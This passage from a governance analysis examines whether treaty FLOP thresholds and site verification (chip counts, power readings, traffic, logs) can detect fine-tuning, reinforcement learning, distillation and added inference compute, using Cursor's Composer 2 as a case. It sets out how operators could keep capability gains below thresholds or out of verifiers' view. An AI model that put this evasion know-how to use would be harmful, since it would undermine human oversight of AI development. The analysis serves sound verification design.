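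Ho and colleagues use their formula to roughly estimate that a developer with a fixed amount of compute would gain about 0.3 points a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The strongest models have gained about 0.55 points a year. An advance as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would then take almost two years instead of one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that if progress depends on scale, abilities would eventually stop improving under a compute limit, though developers might respond by designing algorithms for small runs.

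The fast catch-up rates also depend on someone training larger models first. A developer can use a strong model's output to train another of similar ability with less compute, but Epoch AI points out that this doesn't let anyone surpass the strongest existing model. In the running example, declared runs above 10^26 FLOP remain legal, so followers would keep getting better models to learn from. A ban on large runs would stop these better models from appearing, but operators would still have the models they had already trained.

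## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and small runs

Better algorithms reduce the size of the training run needed for a given ability, but a developer who starts from an existing model can skip the large run. The developer can fine-tune the model, train it further by reinforcement learning, train another model on its answers, connect it to better tools, or let it compute for longer on each question. Most of these methods take far less than 10^26 FLOP, and the last two involve no training.

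The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI increased its pre-training compute a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, pre-training compute has grown little, and companies have put more compute into further training of existing models.

### A 25-minute fine-tuning run

Suppose an operator fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active weights on a billion tokens, about as much text as 7,500 books of 100,000 words each. This takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold in the running example. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization finish it in 25 minutes. The run costs about $600 to $1,300 at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Epoch AI assumes for a similar chip.

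| Hardware | Time at 40% utilization | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 25 minutes | 1.5 MW |
| 256 H100s (one unit) | 99 minutes | 380 kW |
| 16 H100s (two servers) | 26 hours | 24 kW |
| 8 H100s (one server) | 53 hours | 12 kW |

The last two rows fit within the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and the run is well below the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval. Many fine-tuning runs are larger. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is up to 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in 29 days.

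A chip count can't rule out runs this small. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents were all H100s in eight-chip servers, there would be nearly two million servers. Inspectors would have to check 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that one was missing. At the example site, the run would use about 420 of the 2.4 million chip-hours available each day, and if it ran on a single unit, it would send no gradients between units.

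A probe on the chip could still detect fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings included low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute and changes only a small fraction of the weights. LoRA shortens the weight update, the clearest sign of training in the chip's current. Of the disguises they tested, mixing LoRA steps with ordinary inference was the hardest to detect. But even a correct result would show only that the chip was training, which the running example allows without a declaration.

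Kimpson and colleagues designed their whole-site detector to treat small jobs as normal background. In their simulations, both honest and cheating sites had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which together used 10 percent of the variable power. If the example site divided its chips in the same proportions, each job would have about 1,250 H100s and could perform 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, about 2,000 times as much as the billion-token run.

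Power draw in the simulated fine-tuning cycles more slowly than in the large run, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, and drops further in each cycle. A verifier could build a detector for that pattern, but it would raise false alarms at most compliant sites, because AI companies fine-tune models all the time.

### Distillation, better tools and longer answers

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. At the speeds Cankaya calculated, one unit of 256 H100s would take about 43 minutes to write a billion tokens, or about 4 GB of text. A developer could also buy the tokens. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, charges $2.50 per million output tokens for its own coding model (*Introducing Composer 2.5*), so a billion would cost $2,500. The provider's billing records would show the purchase, but not what the customer did with the text.

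*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation can give a developer a model with abilities comparable to a stronger model's for much less compute, possibly keeping the new model below any threshold. Like other ways of catching up, this requires someone to have trained the stronger model first.

Better tools can improve a model's results without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* argues that when software lets a model use tools, keep a memory and work in repeated steps, the ability comes from that software as much as from the model. The same model can therefore score quite differently in different software. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 in Cursor's software and 77.3 in OpenAI's own report, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's safety filters refused three of the tasks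 in Cursor's test, which explains part of the difference.

An operator can also use more compute on each answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights attempts a hard problem 100 times, writing 10,000 tokens each time, and a program picks the best attempt. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, so the job needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP. At 5 percent utilization, which is typical of chips generating text, one H100 would take a little over an hour.

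*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can use much more compute per answer. The gains have a limit. Epoch AI thinks extra compute per answer is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough attempts, but that reinforcement learning also makes new tasks possible.

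The table shows what each kind of evidence would probably reveal at a declared site.

| Method | Chip counts | Power | Traffic | Logs and chip readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing unusual | Training visible near the chip, lost in the background at the site's supply | None between units if the run fits in one | A short training job |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing unusual | Training rhythm from a minority of the chips | Small weight updates one way, trial answers the other | Mostly inference |
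| Distillation | Nothing unusual | Ordinary inference, then fine-tuning | A few gigabytes of text | The stronger model's answers, then a short training job |
| Better tools | Nothing unusual | Ordinary inference | More requests to other programs | Ordinary inference |
| More compute per answer | Nothing unusual | Busier inference | Few answers for the chip-hours used | Long inference jobs |

In the case shown in the last row, a verifier who estimates inference from the tokens that leave the building would miss the 99 discarded attempts and count their chip-hours as unexplained.

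### Why reinforcement learning resembles a busy service

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For mathematics and programming, the model writes several trial answers to a problem, software can score them automatically, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into trial answers, weight updates and scoring. Writing the trial answers is inference, and so is scoring them if another model does it.

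If the model trains once on every token it writes, the trial answers account for about a quarter of the FLOP, because training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as writing it. But chips run much less efficiently when writing text than when training. If they reach 5 percent of peak speed while writing and 40 percent while training, writing takes up about 73 percent of the chip-hours. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a similar ratio of about 1:4 between training and inference compute, and predicts that inference's share will keep growing.

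Low utilization can also keep a long reinforcement learning campaign under a FLOP threshold. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. At the reinforcement learning rates, all 100,000 chips at the example site would perform between 1.2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and the operator could run them for that long without having to declare it.

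Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026, shows how such a campaign can look from outside. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference for the trial answers on clusters in the United States and Europe that needed no direct connection to the cluster updating the weights. After each step, the trainer uploaded only the weight changes to shared cloud storage, and the inference clusters downloaded them. The model has about a trillion weights, but Cursor says the changes compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". One lockstep exchange of gradients for that many weights would take 2 TB.

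Cursor also made the trials as similar as possible to its customers' sessions, because a model learns best from the kind of work it will do later. The trials used the same tools as the product and a copy of its back-end software. Power or traffic readings from one of the inference clusters would therefore probably look like those of a busy coding service, although nobody was trying to hide anything.

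Reinforcement learning would still differ from an ordinary service in some ways. Its weights change at every step, so every inference site would repeatedly receive a file of several gigabytes, whereas an ordinary service may run the same weights for weeks. If the verifier re-ran an answer in a sealed device, the operator would have to supply the version of the weights that produced it, which would reveal the changes. The trial answers would also have no paying customers, but this is weaker evidence because AI companies use a lot of inference internally. Dean and Larsen's proposed job log would record whether the output feeds into training.

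Power readings could show the weight updates if they ran at the same site as the trial answers. If compute were split 1:4 between updates and trial answers, the updates would use about a fifth of it. Kimpson and colleagues tested their tracker on training that used as little as a fifth of a site's variable power, but not with inference running alongside. If the updates ran at another company's site, the inference site's power would have no training rhythm.

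### How much compute goes into later training

Few developers publish how they split compute between pre-training and later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured the best split for small models by stopping pre-training at different points and using the rest of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. Results from a model that small are weak evidence of the exact share at the frontier, but they suggest that developers with larger budgets should use a larger share for reinforcement learning.

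Cursor went much further when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into the Kimi base. Cursor says 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5, which started from the same base, went into additional training. The later training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2, and almost six times as much for Composer 2.5. These figures include continued pre-training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

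If reinforcement learning is as inefficient as the title of the Oxford Martin essay suggests, a large gain from it needs many chip-hours, which should be easier to detect than a 25-minute fine-tuning run. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on this and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

### What the later training added

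Cursor compared Composer 2 with its starting model on three tests. These included CursorBench, which the company based on its engineers' work, and SWE-bench Multilingual, in which models must fix real software problems in several programming languages.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software | Kimi K2.5 as its maker reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | No figure | 61.3 |
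| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 gains most on the test that most resembles its training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, almost all of its gain over Kimi disappears if the comparison uses Moonshot's own score for Kimi, so much of that gain may come from how well each model works with Cursor's software. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still leads by about 11 points when compared with Moonshot's score.

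*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, scored 63 on a coding index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, with each model running in its own maker's software. Cursor therefore came close to the leading companies in coding without pre-training a model from scratch.

Cursor gives no FLOP figures, and its runs were not small. For small runs, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, the extra training that lets a model make good use of longer answers can be "extremely sample- and compute-efficient" and still improve performance significantly. Such training builds on what the model already knows. In a separate experiment, Cursor gave copies of a 30-billion-weight coding model different amounts of extra pre-training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each.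 The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

If later training only makes existing abilities more reliable, rather than creating new ones, testers could estimate what a base model might become by letting it try each task many times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives some support for this premise. For its larger models, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and sometimes fell slightly. In Cursor's own run, however, both the average result and the best of several attempts improved, so a tester who relied on repeated attempts could underestimate what a determined developer would get out of the model.

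### Starting from a released model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published the weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A secret project could therefore start near the frontier and keep its own training small enough to run on a few servers that no inventory lists.

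Specialised training can narrow the gap further. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9, so Composer 2 closed about nine-tenths of the gap. But that training took several times the compute used to train Kimi, and a run of that size is much harder to hide than the billion-token run.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with released weights. They conclude that it isn't feasible to stop people using these models, but that large modifications can feasibly be prevented. Their draft therefore sets a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on later training, which covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

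A run of 10^23 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days at 40 percent utilization. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need six months, so the cap and the cluster limit together make such a run slow. A run of 6 × 10^20 FLOP would still fit easily within both limits.

### Counting later training toward the total

The states in the running example could close one gap by counting compute per model instead of per run. An operator could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then add three runs of 10^25 each. No single run would exceed 10^26, but the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, so under the per-model count the operator would have to declare the model at the third added run.

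Counting compute cumulatively also requires an exemption for small changes. Once a model's training has used more than 10^26 FLOP, even a 25-minute adjustment would produce a model above the threshold, so the operator would have to declare every routine update. The exemption should apply to the total compute of all changes since the last declaration, because an operator could otherwise avoid declaring a large change by splitting it into small ones.

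The states would also have to decide whether to count the trial answers in reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definition doesn't mention trial answers. By the arithmetic above, counting them adds a third to the FLOP count. If the rule leaves them out, the operator has a reason to label as much of the campaign as possible "inference".

Outside evidence can't show which model a run started from. A meter on the chips would record the same kind of training whether the operator began with random weights or an existing model. Fingerprints like the ones Shavit proposed could confirm a declared parent if the first fingerprint of the new run matched the parent's last one. They couldn't reveal a parent the operator left out, because changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint. To test a claim that a model is new, the verifier would need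 to check the start of training in a sealed device.

Distillation breaks the link, because the new model inherits none of the old model's weights. The European Commission's method includes the compute used to generate the training text. For the billion-token example, that would add 2 × 10^20 FLOP if the stronger model also had 100 billion active weights. Training the stronger model might have taken 10^26 FLOP. If the method counted that too, a developer who trained on web pages written by chatbots might have to add the training compute of every one of those chatbots.

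### Registers, tests and control of release

The states could also keep a register of every large model, its parent and each later run, but it would depend on honest reporting. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek. A verifier with access to a model's outputs might find similar clues, but an operator who wanted to hide the parent could remove them with further training.

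Testing shows what a model can do, however it was trained, but the result can change with the tools and the amount of compute per answer that testers choose. Testers would also have to test later versions, which is impossible for an open-weight model because thousands of people may be making versions that nobody reports. The most useful test before such a model is released would therefore let testers fine-tune it themselves, which the developer could allow on its own computers without handing over the weights.

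Controls on releasing weights apply earlier. If a developer keeps the weights private and sells access, it can identify its customers and watch for large-scale distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that models using a lot of compute per answer may push users towards cloud services, which can check who their customers are. But a release can't be undone, and making released models resistant to modification is still an unsolved problem (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*).

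*Beyond Training* rated 20 ways to govern the use of finished models and found that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into a model. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's rules for its customers, can still work after fine-tuning, but only while the model stays on that company's machines.

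| Reply | What the verifier can check without the model or its outputs | What needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Count later training toward the total | Rough compute of each large run | Which model the run started from |
| Cap later training separately | Large runs at declared sites | Whether a run is later training or a new model |
| Register models and their descendants | Whether the entries fit the known training runs | Whether a listed parent is the true one |
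| Test capabilities | Nothing | Outputs; fine-tuning access for a stronger test |
| Control release | Whether the developer has published the weights | Whether customers are distilling the model, which needs records of its outputs |
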